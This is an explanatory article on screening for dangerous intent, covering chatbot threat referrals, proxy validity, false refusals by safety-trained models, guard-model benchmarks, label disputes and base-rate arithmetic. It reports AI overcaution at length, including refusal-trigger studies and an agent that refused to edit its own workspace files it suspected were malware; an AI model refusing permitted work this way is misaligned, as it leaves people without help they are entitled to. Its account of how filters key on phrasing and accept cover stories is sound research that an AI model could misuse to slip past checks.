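# Screening for Dangerous Intent: When Visible Signs Do Not Match the Capacity to Do Harm

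## What do these systems measure, and what is capacity to harm?

Screening for dangerous intent sorts people, messages, payments or programs by how likely they are to lead to deliberate harm. Chatbot companies screen conversations, banks screen transfers, schools screen pupils' accounts and camera feeds, and security teams screen software. Nobody can observe intent to harm, so operators infer it from what their systems can record, such as words, shapes, patterns of behaviour and personal details. Many people who show alarming signs could not or would not hurt anyone, while some who could hurt many people show no signs.

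In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversation, staff reviewed it, and the company reported him to the FBI. The message was good evidence that he was furious and some evidence that he meant it, but it did not establish whether he could do it. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, an article for the South Korean outlet iNews24, that the man told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. Neither claim is neutral evidence, because the lawyer was speaking for a client and the man may have been boasting.

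Much of the other evidence came from outside the chat. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on the *Palm Beach Post*, the woman had repeatedly tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers, and detectives compared the chat logs with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The plea does not establish whether he would have killed her, and nobody can find that out after an arrest.

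In a Massachusetts case from August 2026, prosecutors charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports their statement that he had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. The charges are unproven. A request for a story is a very weak sign of intent, since a great many people write about murder. If the prosecutors are right, the teenager who killed two people had used milder wording than the man who made an explicit threat but may have had no gun.

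### Intent, capacity and proxy

Intent is a person's aim to cause harm. Capacity to harm is the skill, means, access and opportunity a person or program would need to cause it. A proxy is something a system observes in place of what its designers want to measure. For example, a threatening sentence is a proxy for intent, and a gun-shaped outline on a camera feed is a proxy for means. A flag is the system's mark that a message, person, payment or object needs action or review.

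Capacity has four parts. Skill is knowing how to do the thing and being able to do it, means are the tools and money, access is a way to reach the target, and opportunity is a time when nothing stands in the way. The Florida man needed little skill, his means were in dispute, and he had access because he knew where the woman exercised. The court's conditions addressed these parts almost one by one. It banned him from having firearms, forbade contact with her and put an electronic monitor on his ankle for two years. It also required a course of psychological treatment, the only condition that addressed what he wanted.

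A person generally needs all the parts together, though money can buy skill and a friend can lend the means. Hard projects fail when a single part is missing. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) cites political scientist John Mueller's count of twenty steps a terrorist group must complete to build its own nuclear weapon, where failure or detection at any step ends the attempt.

Security professionals have long separated intent from capability. The 2010 *Risk Lexicon* of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) distinguishes an adversary, who may have the intent to do harm without the capability, from a threat, which has both. The prison and probation service of England and Wales also scores the two separately. Its Extremism Risk Guidance 22+, an assessment that psychologists and probation officers complete for people with extremism convictions, has six items on intent and three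 on capability. The capability items are personal knowledge and skills; access to networks, funding and equipment; and criminal history.

*The Extremism Risk Guidance 22+* (Elliott, Randhawa-Horne and Hambly, 2023) tested how well these items work in 310 completed reports. The intent items passed the threshold for reliability, a statistical estimate of how consistent the answers are. The capability items fell short, and criminal history did badly on every metric. This may be partly because the capability scale has only three items. But criminal history is also an odd measure of ability, because it records what the authorities know someone has done, which may differ a good deal from what that person can do now. So capacity, like intent, is measured by proxy, though often by better proxies, since an investigator can check whether a man owns a gun but not whether he means what he types.

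The reason to consider ability anyway is that intent is so unreliable a guide. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time, which makes the user's ability another important factor. Software can also look more dangerous than it is. They mention two programs, FraudGPT and WormGPT, whose makers presented them as aids to cyberattack and reportedly claimed abilities the programs did not have.

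The best-known way of combining the two quantities dates from the Cold War. Defence analysts have an adage that threat equals capability times intent, and Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who put it like this:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was writing about disarmament. Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the product is zero if either factor is, so a rival can stop seeming threatening by losing either its weapons or the wish to use them. Singer wanted to transfer the weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Soviet Union fell instead, which ended the intent.

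The common version of the adage leaves out that Singer wrote of *perception* and of *estimated* quantities. He was multiplying one side's guesses about the other. Intent has no units, and Greenhough calls the expression a quasi-formula. It also treats intent and capability as separate, although a person who badly wants to do harm may try to acquire the means, and it omits accidents. It is still a useful check on reasoning, because even a good estimate of one factor does not give the product.

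Stigler's checklist for officers who assess hostile states also separates intent from ability to act. To judge intent, the officer considers whether a leader is posturing for an audience at home. To judge ability, the officer considers means, opportunities and obstacles. Stigler notes that when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats "We will bury you" in 1956, he may have been speaking to his own Politburo. Stigler deliberately leans towards scepticism to counter alarmist writing, and the checklist is for assessing states, not individuals. But individuals also say threatening things for reasons other than a plan to act, which is why threat assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one.

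Crossing the signs a system can observe with what a person could really do gives four cases:

| | Little capacity to harm | Real capacity to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming signs | A pupil who has failed an exam posts that he will blow up the school. He has no explosives and no idea how to get any. | A sacked worker tells friends he will shoot his old manager. He owns a rifle and knows when she leaves the building. |
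| No alarming signs | Someone asks a chatbot for a bread recipe. | A payroll clerk holds the passwords to the company's accounts and writes nothing unusual. |

Almost any text filter will flag the pupil, and none will flag the clerk. But the table leaves out intent, and nearly everyone who would be grouped with the clerk is harmless. Surgeons, pilots and pharmacists could all do great damage and almost never want to, so an alarm based on capacity alone would nearly always be false. The clerk becomes dangerous when she decides to steal, and her messages may look the same as before. The pupil's post still matters, because a threat can frighten people and can be a crime whoever makes it, but it is poor evidence that an explosion is coming.

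### When a proxy is a valid measure

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought a vocabulary for this problem from the social sciences into computing. Many computer systems try to measure things nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Designers infer these from things they can observe, using a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links the two. Even measuring height requires assumptions. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to the true height, but the heights people report on dating websites do not, because both men and women exaggerate, men more than women.

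A sound measure has to be reliable, so that similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A measure also has to be valid, meaning that it captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree, so no single test can permanently establish that a proxy is valid.

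Several of those aspects set demanding requirements for software that scores messages for violent intent. The scores should look plausible, but they usually do, and this proves little. They should reflect everything relevant to intent and should not rise with something unrelated, such as a taste for crime fiction. They should agree with measures that researchers have validated. Agreement with a second filter built on the same kind of wording is weak evidence, since two measures with the same flaw will agree. The scores should also predict facts the software never used, such as whether police later found a written plan. The same requirements apply when a language model does the judging. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine such models, and separates random error from systematic error, which repetition does not average away.

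A proxy may fail because it is only correlated with the target. Many American healthcare systems choose patients for extra care using software, much of which predicts the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Sicker patients tend to cost more. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues in which only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black. Violent language is a similar proxy for violent intent. It accompanies intent often enough to be useful, but it also appears in grief, jokes, screenplays and police work.

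Poor labels cause another problem, because software that learns from examples learns to predict whatever the labels record. COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Some arrests are mistaken, and many crimes lead to no arrest. A model could predict these arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffended, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error because it uses the same label. Similarly, if content-screening software is trained on reviewers' opinions about which messages look threatening, it learns to predict those opinions.

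Finally, people change their behaviour once a proxy is in use. When school districts tied money and jobs to scores based on pupils' test results, teachers taught to the test and schools manipulated their numbers. DHS uses the term "adaptive risk" for threats from people who can change their conduct in response to protective measures. A careful person who learns that a company reads alarming messages can stop writing them. Huxiu warns that users who fear monitoring may also censor themselves, which would hide people who need help. Testing a system on old records cannot expose this failure, because people had no reason to change their behaviour when the records were made.

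### From flag to action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a broadly typical process. It starts with automated detection, which includes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that users and outsiders can also report content. Trained staff then assess a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They may dismiss it, ban the account, or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police, a step known as a referral. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions. Banks commonly work in a similar order, with a model's score going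 to an analyst before a payment is blocked.

OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Human reviewers cannot observe intent directly either. They mostly have more text, which can help them tell a screenplay from a diary, but they cannot search a flat or interview a former girlfriend. OpenAI partly allows for this by keeping its referral criteria flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of planned violence in a chat, even if they have already decided on all three.

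Each later stage in the chain can throw out a mistaken flag, but none can recover a case that detection missed unless somebody reports it.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, such as the pupil's post if the system is meant to find bombers. A false negative is a dangerous case that the system does not flag, such as the clerk who has decided to steal. The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are truly dangerous, and it depends only on who or what is screened. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous. Recall is the share of truly dangerous cases that the system flags.

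Precision and recall are easy to confuse. A vendor who promises that a product catches nearly every threat is making a claim about recall, not precision. An operator can usually raise recall by flagging weaker signs, though this lowers precision somewhat. Where dangerous cases are rare, most flags can be false even if the system seldom errs.

All of these measures depend on what counts as "truly dangerous", and organisations do not always define it the same way. OpenAI's reviewers consider both whether an exchange breaks the company's rules and whether the user may carry out violence. If someone who could not hurt anyone sends a threat, flagging it is correct under a rule against threats but a false positive as a warning of violence. A company that reports high precision in detecting rule-breaking may therefore know very little about its precision in detecting danger.

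## Why do language-model filters react to wording?

Chatbot companies screen messages in two main ways. A filter, often called a guard model, is a separate program that labels messages safe or unsafe. Safety training teaches the chatbot itself to decline harmful requests. Both methods can misjudge a message's purpose because of its wording. Researchers call it a false refusal when a language model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

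Paul Röttger and colleagues built an early test for this, *XSTest* (2023). One of its 250 harmless questions asks where to buy a can of coke, and a matching harmful question replaces "can" with "gram." A program that has learned to associate "buy" and "coke" with drug dealing will tend to treat the two questions alike, although any human reader would know from the word "can" that the first is about a soft drink.

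### How a word becomes a warning sign

Safety training in its simplest form starts with a collection of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Training adjusts the model so that those refusals become more probable. Developers usually mix in ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, since otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise roughly like this:

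Loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

Each loss is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on refusing. The formula does not mark which part of a harmful request made it harmful, so the model learns to associate refusal with the whole text.

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless phrases in harmful requests that training links to refusal. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. The deception is the harmful part, but training also links the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" to refusal. The model may then refuse somebody who asks for help with a wedding video.

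To test the idea, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They then rewrote each cleaned request into three versions, each further from the original than the last. The third version no longer mentioned the cabinet and was only a vague question about safely obtaining office documents.

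Before training, a version of the Llama 3 model without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of the most distant rewrites. This gap is the evidence for triggers, because a model that had simply become more cautious would have refused both sets about equally. With α at 1, the model refused 100% of the cleaned requests and 96.4% of the most distant rewrites, but this result is less informative because that model had seen no helpful answers in training.

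Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced the link to single words. They used 256 harmful training requests built around five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. Most of the training replies explained what was wrong with the request without a stock refusal. For one word at a time, they put a refusal sentence before the explanation. They then asked each trained model 50 harmless questions per word.

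Adding the refusal to requests containing "shoot" cut the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered from 88% to 72%. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. The effect was weaker for the other words. For "kill", the share fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but adding the refusal to requests containing any of the other four words also lowered it to 42%, so most of the drop had little to do with the word "money".

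The stock refusal itself seems to do much of the damage. Kim and Kim trained four small models on replies of different kinds and then tested them on harmless questions from *XSTest* and on harmful requests from another collection, MaliciousInstruct. These are the results for two of the models:

| Reply used in safety training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
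|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

A model can learn from a few alarming words when to produce a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", because the sentence fits any harmful request. To explain why counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to recognize that the request is about counterfeiting. When Kim and Kim opened every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with safety, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions instead of 71%. Any fixed opening apparently makes the model more likely to rely on shallow cues.

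Their remedy takes little work, but it led the models to answer a few more harmful requests. Answering 8% of such requests is much worse than answering none if they are dangerous enough. Kim and Kim also used small models that they had trained themselves on about 1,300 examples, so the percentages are evidence of a mechanism, not estimates of any commercial chatbot's refusal rate.

### Measuring false refusals

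*XSTest* attributed the false refusals it found to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models were too sensitive to certain words and phrases. One version of Llama 2 replied that a question about blowing up a balloon was "not meaningful". *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) noted that by 2024 Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of the harmless questions in *XSTest* properly.

Cui and colleagues set out to build a larger and harder test. They had one language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five harmless ones that might still be refused. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which the team selected about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. They also kept 600 harmful prompts so that a model could not score well by answering everything.

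One study tested 32 models and ranked them twice, by how many harmful prompts each refused and by how many hard harmless prompts each refused. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the models that looked safest mostly refused more harmless prompts too. Much of the difference between models seems to have been in how readily they refused rather than in how well they could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. However, newer models tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

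There is some reason to discount the 0.89. The harmless prompts began as harmful ones, so the two are unusually hard to tell apart. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 2% of the prompts that passed the vote may be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard set, because a harmful prompt that slipped through is the sort that several models would refuse.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, introduced the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark, with 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts, and judged the replies by hand. Counting partial refusals, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the harmless prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. As in OR-Bench, more refusals of harmless prompts went with more refusals of harmful ones. Qwen2-VL refused about 91% of the harmful prompts, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1.

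Refusal rates varied widely by type of prompt, which the averages do not show. All four models answered every request for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of sarin. But Qwen2-VL refused 57% of role-play prompts, such as one addressed to a mage who kills with dream magic. DeepSeek-Coder fully or partly refused 80% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. Some of those partial refusals seem reasonable, because Yuan and colleagues counted replies that the model did not know the number as partial refusals.

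A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful as developers train models on it. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore generated a new set for each model. They trained a small classifier to imitate the model's refusals, identified the words that most influenced it, and had GPT-4o-mini write new harmless prompts containing those words. Repeating this for 25 models produced 450,000 prompts, which they call OverBench. Google's Gemma models refused harmless prompts most often, followed by Microsoft's Phi, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models refused them least often. Refusals fell with model size in the Llama family but rose with it in the Gemma and Qwen families.

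OverBench is a search for weak points, so its rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use even if every prompt were perfect. The models in both collections are also fairly old. The four that Yuan and colleagues tested came out between June 2024 and January 2025. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six more recent models and found the older false-refusal suites "close to saturated".

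Newer and more specialised tests still produce high false-refusal rates, so it is too early to conclude that the problem has gone. For spoken requests, *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports average rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. *Health-ORSC-Bench* tested 30 models, including GPT-5, on harmless health questions and found that safety-focused models often refused up to 80% of the hardest ones. Those questions were chosen for their ambiguity, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to the rate for typical health questions.

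Extra context can make a model refuse more harmless requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found this effect when prompts mentioned a legal setting, in tests of small models of the kind a court or law firm might run on its own computers. The legal setting should have counted in the user's favour, but it acted as another warning sign. Security professionals have met a similar problem. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, can also misjudge files. In preliminary runs for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally suspected that files in its own workspace were malware and refused to edit them.

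### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows what a detector has learned, which a refusal rate does not. The paper studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes while processing a text). Probes are attractive as safety detectors because they need little compute and seem to draw on whatever the large model has extracted from the text.

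Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to recognise harm should classify the original prompts as harmful and the rewritten ones as harmless.

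The probes did very well on the original prompts but very badly on the cleaned versions. When a probe used hidden states from Gemma-3-4b-it, with harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary ones from Dolly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5%. Every cleaned prompt was harmless, so the probe wrongly flagged 72.5% of them as harmful. Across all pairings of models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

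Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts so that they no longer had the form of the harmful originals. For Gemma and AdvBench, this time with ordinary prompts from another collection, accuracy rose from 24.4% back to 82.7%. With two other models it reached 96% or more. Paraphrasing changed only the phrasing of these harmless prompts, so the probes must have been reacting largely to phrasing. Single words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in *XSTest*. A naive Bayes classifier that just counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original task.

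Reliance on phrasing also makes filters miss harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and tested them on others, the probes caught at most 43% of the new harmful prompts. One probe was 99.4% accurate on data like its training set but caught none of the harmful prompts in a collection called HarmBench. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen neither these misses nor the false positives on harmless prompts in a familiar form.

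The experiment does not establish that chatbots themselves are so easily fooled. When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified them correctly 96.5–100% of the time. However, those prompts came from the original datasets, and the cleaned prompts would have been a harder test. Some of the cleaning was also clumsy. GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding substitutes, and in one sample it changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

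### Training on the triggers

If training attaches refusals to harmless phrases, an obvious remedy is to give the model helpful answers to requests that contain those phrases. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples made from the refusal triggers in their harmful training data. They compared the result with the usual approach, which used about 22,000 general harmless examples from a dataset called Alpaca. These are the figures for the Llama 3 model:

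| | Before safety training | Trained with general examples | Trained with trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SorryBench prompts not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Choosing the right harmless examples mattered more than having many of them. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with looser rewrites, refusals of everyday requests rose back to between 55% and 60%. But the comparison with the rival model favours the method, because a model that refuses nearly all school maths is a weak baseline. The improved model still refused everyday requests four times as often as before safety training, and it let through more harmful prompts than the rival did. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases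 such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the measurement also depended on wording.

Yuan and colleagues tried three methods that reduce the influence of trigger words when the model answers, without retraining it. On all four Llama models they tested, each method made the model answer more of the harmless prompts but also more of the harmful ones. In the worst case, the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 28.5% to 44%. One would expect this if trigger words are weak evidence that a prompt is harmful, and not just noise.

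### Training a classifier to state the intent

Most guard models go straight from the prompt to a label, but in *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained theirs to write a sentence about what the user is trying to achieve before giving the label. They chose training prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier, which had predicted a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Human annotators wrote the intent behind each prompt and judged whether it was harmful, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

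Their best model learned by trial and error. For each prompt it produced 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward calculated as follows:

Reward = format × label × length × intent

Another language model produced the intent score by comparing the stated intent with the human one. An attempt with the wrong label scored zero, even if it described the intent well.

Ferrao and colleagues' model averaged an F1 score of 0.836 over five benchmarks. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The same small Llama model scored 0.749 without the training, and GPT-5.4, the best general model in the comparison, scored 0.815. To test whether intent was responsible for the gain, they also trained a version that had to state an intent but was rewarded only for the format and the label. It scored 0.818, so the intent reward added about 0.02, nearly all of it from *XSTest* and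 a set of real user conversations. The intent reward slightly lowered the score on two of the five benchmarks.

Some of the remaining mistakes show how strongly wording can affect the classifier. In several cases its simplest version correctly described a harmless intent but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. The reward-trained model gave nearly the same description and the right label. On two of the three datasets that Ferrao and colleagues examined by hand, however, most of the simplest version's errors (64% and 69%) were harmful prompts labelled safe. Often it had accepted a cover story. All three of the more advanced versions they tried repeated about 30% of its errors, including some on dual-use requests.

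A stated intent seems to be no more than a better proxy. The annotators worked from the prompts alone, and nobody asked the people who wrote them what they wanted. The classifier therefore learns to produce a careful reader's interpretation of a text. This is useful for telling a can of coke from a gram of coke, but it cannot distinguish between two people who send the same text. Cui and colleagues quote a request from a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could send the same message, and the most faithful one-sentence summary would still describe a shopkeeper. The summary would also contain nothing about the sender's capacity to do harm.

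The same limit applies to *DT-Guard* (2026), another guard model, which is trained on data labeled first for intent, then for type of risk, then for the safety of the message. A developer can partly avoid the question of who is asking by judging how dangerous the answer would be.

### Disputed labels

All of these scores measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, which are often open to dispute. When Ferrao and colleagues' annotators relabelled prompts from an existing dataset, they matched the original labels only 72% of the time. The selected prompts were unusually difficult, so agreement across a whole dataset would be higher. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

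In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models that labelled the same items from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, disagreed on 10–20% of them. Models from the same family also disagreed. Because a different set of annotators could have changed so many of the labels used to score filters, a two-point lead in F1 is a weak reason to choose one filter over another.

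Developers of guard models have begun to dispute benchmark labels. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) present a very small guard model from Fastino Labs and attribute some of its apparent errors to questionable labels and others to trigger words used figuratively. Its average score on prompts was within two points of the best of six much larger rivals. But on replies to *XSTest* questions it scored 74.3 out of 100, against 94.7 for the best rival, so questionable labels cannot explain all of its trouble with trigger words.

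*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 cases in which its guard model disagreed with a benchmark. The developers attributed 731 to wrong labels and 648 to the model, and called 41 controversial. If they were right, about half of the model's apparent errors were not errors. However, they were judging their own product, and they reviewed only disagreements, so they would have missed any cases in which the model was scored as correct for matching a wrong label.

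Some disputes have no right answer. For example, whether a chatbot should play an assassin in a fantasy game is a policy decision, and two sensible companies could decide it differently. DT-Guard's developers relabelled prompts as "Borderline" when repeated votes were split. Ferrao and colleagues let annotators mark their uncertainty on a four-point scale but reduced the ratings to safe or harmful for training, which discards the information that a case was close.

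### Dialect and identity terms

Text filters reacted to wording before chatbots existed, and their errors have harmed some groups more than others. Dixon and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), studied software that scored comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, because people often used it as an insult. Classifiers trained on such data gave high toxicity scores to plain statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless text that contained the same identity terms, and Xue and colleagues applied much the same remedy to refusal triggers eight years later.

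Bias against a dialect is harder to fix, because the labels themselves may be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from human annotators. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. Adding more examples would not help if annotators labelled them in the same way.

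Neither study measured current chatbots, whose rates could be much lower. OverBench may show a trace of the problem. Pu and colleagues found that the word fragment "ians", which ends "Asians" and "Christians" but also "musicians", was among the strongest triggers for the Qwen and Gemma models. Identity terms are a plausible explanation, because the researchers had trained their imitation classifiers partly on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. They did not test this explanation.

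## How often is a flag right, and how can anyone find out?

Benchmarks such as *XSTest* measure how often a filter reacts to harmless prompts, but someone who has to act on a flag needs to know the system's precision, which is the chance that a flag is right.

### A million accounts

Precision depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

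Precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all cases that the system flags, rightly or wrongly.

A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people who mean to hurt someone and could do it. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff then review every flag, keeping 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

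| | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | about 8 | about 20 | 29% |

The detector wrongly flags one harmless account in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong, because the company has nearly 100,000 harmless accounts for each dangerous one. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, a guide to the screening of airline passenger records by the campaign group epicenter.works, gives a similar example. A city has 100 terrorists among a million inhabitants, and a system that errs 1% of the time flags 99 of them along with 9,999 innocent people. Precision is again about 1%, because dangerous people are ten times as common in the city as among the company's accounts, but the false-positive rate is also ten times as high.

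Better recall would hardly help the company. If the detector caught all 10 dangerous accounts, its precision would still be only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only nine or ten of the 999,990 harmless accounts. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is also what limits software that looks for intruders in computer systems. Schneier, in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quotes another writer's essay that applies the argument to FAST, a US programme for screening travellers, and assumes a base rate of one terrorist in a million people. At that base rate, the company's detector would be right about once in every 1,100 flags.

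The invented detector is also better than some real ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) examined a text safety classifier at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly, but only 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning generally improved overall accuracy. A detector with the better of these results would find 4 of the 10 dangerous accounts and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

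Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a system classifies correctly, hides the problem. The company's detector is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.999% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but removing nothing would have been 94% accurate. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining accuracy, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret the term as precision and recall.

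Human review greatly improves precision in the example, but it also throws out one of the nine dangerous accounts, so the recall of the whole process falls from 90% to 81%. The assumption that reviewers keep only 2% of the false flags is generous too, because they read the same words that set off the detector, and a message that misled the software may well mislead them. If they kept 10% of the false flags, precision after review would be about 7.5% instead of 29%.

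The precision a flag needs depends on what the operator does with it. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false and that people accept them because a false one does little harm. A flag that is right 1% of the time might justify showing a user a helpline number, but it is a poor reason to send armed police to someone's home.

### When two people send the same message

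Bayes' rule also has a form that uses odds, which makes it easier to see how much a single piece of evidence can do:

Odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among dangerous people than among harmless ones. For the company's detector it is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900. The odds that a person is dangerous start at about 1 to 100,000, and a flag multiplies them by 900, to 9 to 1,000. A reviewer's decision to keep the flag has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 2%, or 45, which raises the odds to 405 to 1,000, the same 29% probability as in the table.

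Now suppose that users A and B send exactly the same message. The likelihood ratio of the text describes everyone who might write it, so it is the same for both of them, and it cancels when one compares their odds:

Odds for A / odds for B = (A's odds before the message × A's other evidence) / (B's odds before the message × B's other evidence)

No text filter can tell a shopkeeper from a shoplifter if both send the same message asking about shoplifting methods. A better classifier might more accurately estimate how likely people who send that message are to intend harm, but it would give both of them the same estimate.

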